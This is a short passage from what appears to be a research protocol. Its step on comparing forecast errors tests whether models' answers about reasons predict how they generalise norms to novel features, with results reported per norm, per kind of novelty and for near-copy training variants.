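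7. **Compare the errors.** A measure has predictive value if adding it reduces the errors for models that played no part in fitting the forecast. Report the result separately for each norm and each kind of novelty, and for the variants that trained on near-copies. If the answers about reasons improve the forecasts for the missing feature and the changed-feature scores don't, real models will have behaved as the confidentiality example suggests.
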